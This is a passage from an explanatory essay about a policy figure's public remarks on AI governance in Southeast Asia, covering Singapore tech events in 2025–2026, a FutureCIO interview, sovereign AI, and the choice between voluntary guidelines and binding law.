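The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Few people want to license every chatbot or let hospitals use untested diagnostic systems. Brimble's proposal to enforce audits in healthcare, finance and education would be a compromise. Most countries already have regulators for banks and hospitals, so governments could add AI duties in those sectors first and leave the rest to the ASEAN Guide. Companies that operate in several countries would still face different rules in each, the problem Forbes raised in her 2026 statement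 for Qlik. Vietnam's law adds to that problem, even if it protects people in Vietnam better than a guideline would.

### Singapore, October 2025

Forbes returned to the subject at Tech Week Singapore on 8 October 2025. She was the only speaker listed for the session, held in the event's theatre for cloud and AI infrastructure. There is no transcript. According to Tech Week Singapore's abstract, *Driving the Responsible Development and Use of Generative AI in ASEAN* (2025), the session would examine how the private sector "can lead in the responsible adoption of AI", draw on AIAPI's recent publications, and offer practical strategies for ethical standards, data privacy and governance.

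Where the rules are voluntary, companies lead even if no one asks them to, because they decide which parts of the Guide to adopt. It is more useful to ask what would make them lead well. The abstract suggests collaboration within industry, which can spread good methods quickly but can also produce a standard low enough for every member to meet. The abstract is publicity for a trade event, so it doesn't show that Forbes rejects regulation.

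### Asia Tech x Singapore and the FutureCIO interview, May 2026

Her next scheduled appearance in Singapore was at Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology event that a government agency and the events company Informa organise. She has one speaker page for the AI Summit Singapore, dated 20–22 May 2026, and another for the main event, which now shows the dates of the 2027 edition, 26–28 May. The two pages probably refer to one engagement, because Asia Tech x Singapore's *Global Technology Leaders to Convene at ATxEnterprise 2026* (2026) describes the AI Summit as part of ATxEnterprise, the commercial half of the event. Neither page lists a session title or fellow panellists.

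Asia Tech x Singapore's *6 Years of Tech Brilliance* also lists Forbes as an ATxEnterprise speaker, along with the United Nations' head of data and AI and executives from Singtel and the bank OCBC. Ministers and senior officials mostly meet at the other half of Asia Tech x Singapore, an invitation-only summit in a different venue.

Forbes explained her views on the region more fully in a video call with the trade publication FutureCIO shortly before the event. *Rule of law much needed for AI use to thrive* (8 May 2026), the resulting article, mixes quotation with paraphrase. It is the best source for her views on ASEAN, because Tech Policy Press lists her as a contributor but shows no articles by her.

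Her main point was that laws, including cyber laws, must stand above political interests. Without that, she said, "we don't have any basis to even start" thinking about responsible AI. She saw this as the larger challenge at a time of war between the United States and Iran. The argument makes sense for both binding and voluntary rules. A binding AI law does little good if a government enforces it only against its opponents, and customers can rely more on a company's voluntary promise about their data when a court will hear a complaint about fraud. But the argument does not settle whether a country with reliable courts should pass an AI law.

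Forbes said ASEAN had "really woken up" in the past year and was building its independence, because it could not fully rely on the current global powers. She said Southeast Asian governments wanted something that reflected the region's values, not a "copy-and-paste" version of Silicon Valley. She didn't say what those values were. ASEAN includes democracies, one-party states and an absolute monarchy, and their governments would disagree about how freely the police should be able to use facial recognition. The ASEAN Guide avoids such disputes by keeping its principles general.

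She gave SEA-LION as her example of independence. It is a Singapore-led project to build language models that understand Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and other languages of the region. The project is a good example of adapting AI to local needs but a weaker one of independence, because its developers built several versions on models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

She also raised sovereign AI, a country's ability to run AI on infrastructure it controls, and said that some ASEAN markets lack data centres and reliable power grids. In the same article, Tanya Ahuja of the American data centre company Equinix said that the company used to buy land and then arrange the electricity, but now looks for power first. Equinix is building its first data centre in Thailand, which will give Thai businesses more computing power nearby but will not give Thailand control over it.

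Singapore has also chosen binding rules for energy. In February 2026 it announced plans for a law that would limit a data centre's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of its total energy use to the energy its computers use. A government can measure that ratio with a meter, whereas fairness in a hiring system is much harder to define and test. This difference may explain Singapore's caution about AI law better than any general dislike of regulation does.

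FutureCIO reports Forbes as saying that governments must regulate companies without slowing innovation, and must find that balance quickly. She wanted governments to understand AI better so they could govern it effectively. She did not mention the ASEAN Guide or say whether the region needs binding rules. "Regulate" suggests law, but people in the field also use the word for guidelines.

Forbes's concern about corporate power tends to support the case for binding rules. She said there were signs that some technology vendors already had more power than governments, and that companies were lobbying over the design of laws. If so, relying on those companies to volunteer is a poor safeguard. But lobbying can also weaken a statute, and a small government may get better terms from a large vendor by negotiating together with its neighbours. Forbes called for more regional cooperation to make ASEAN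 collectively stronger, but she did not say that it should bargain with vendors as a group.
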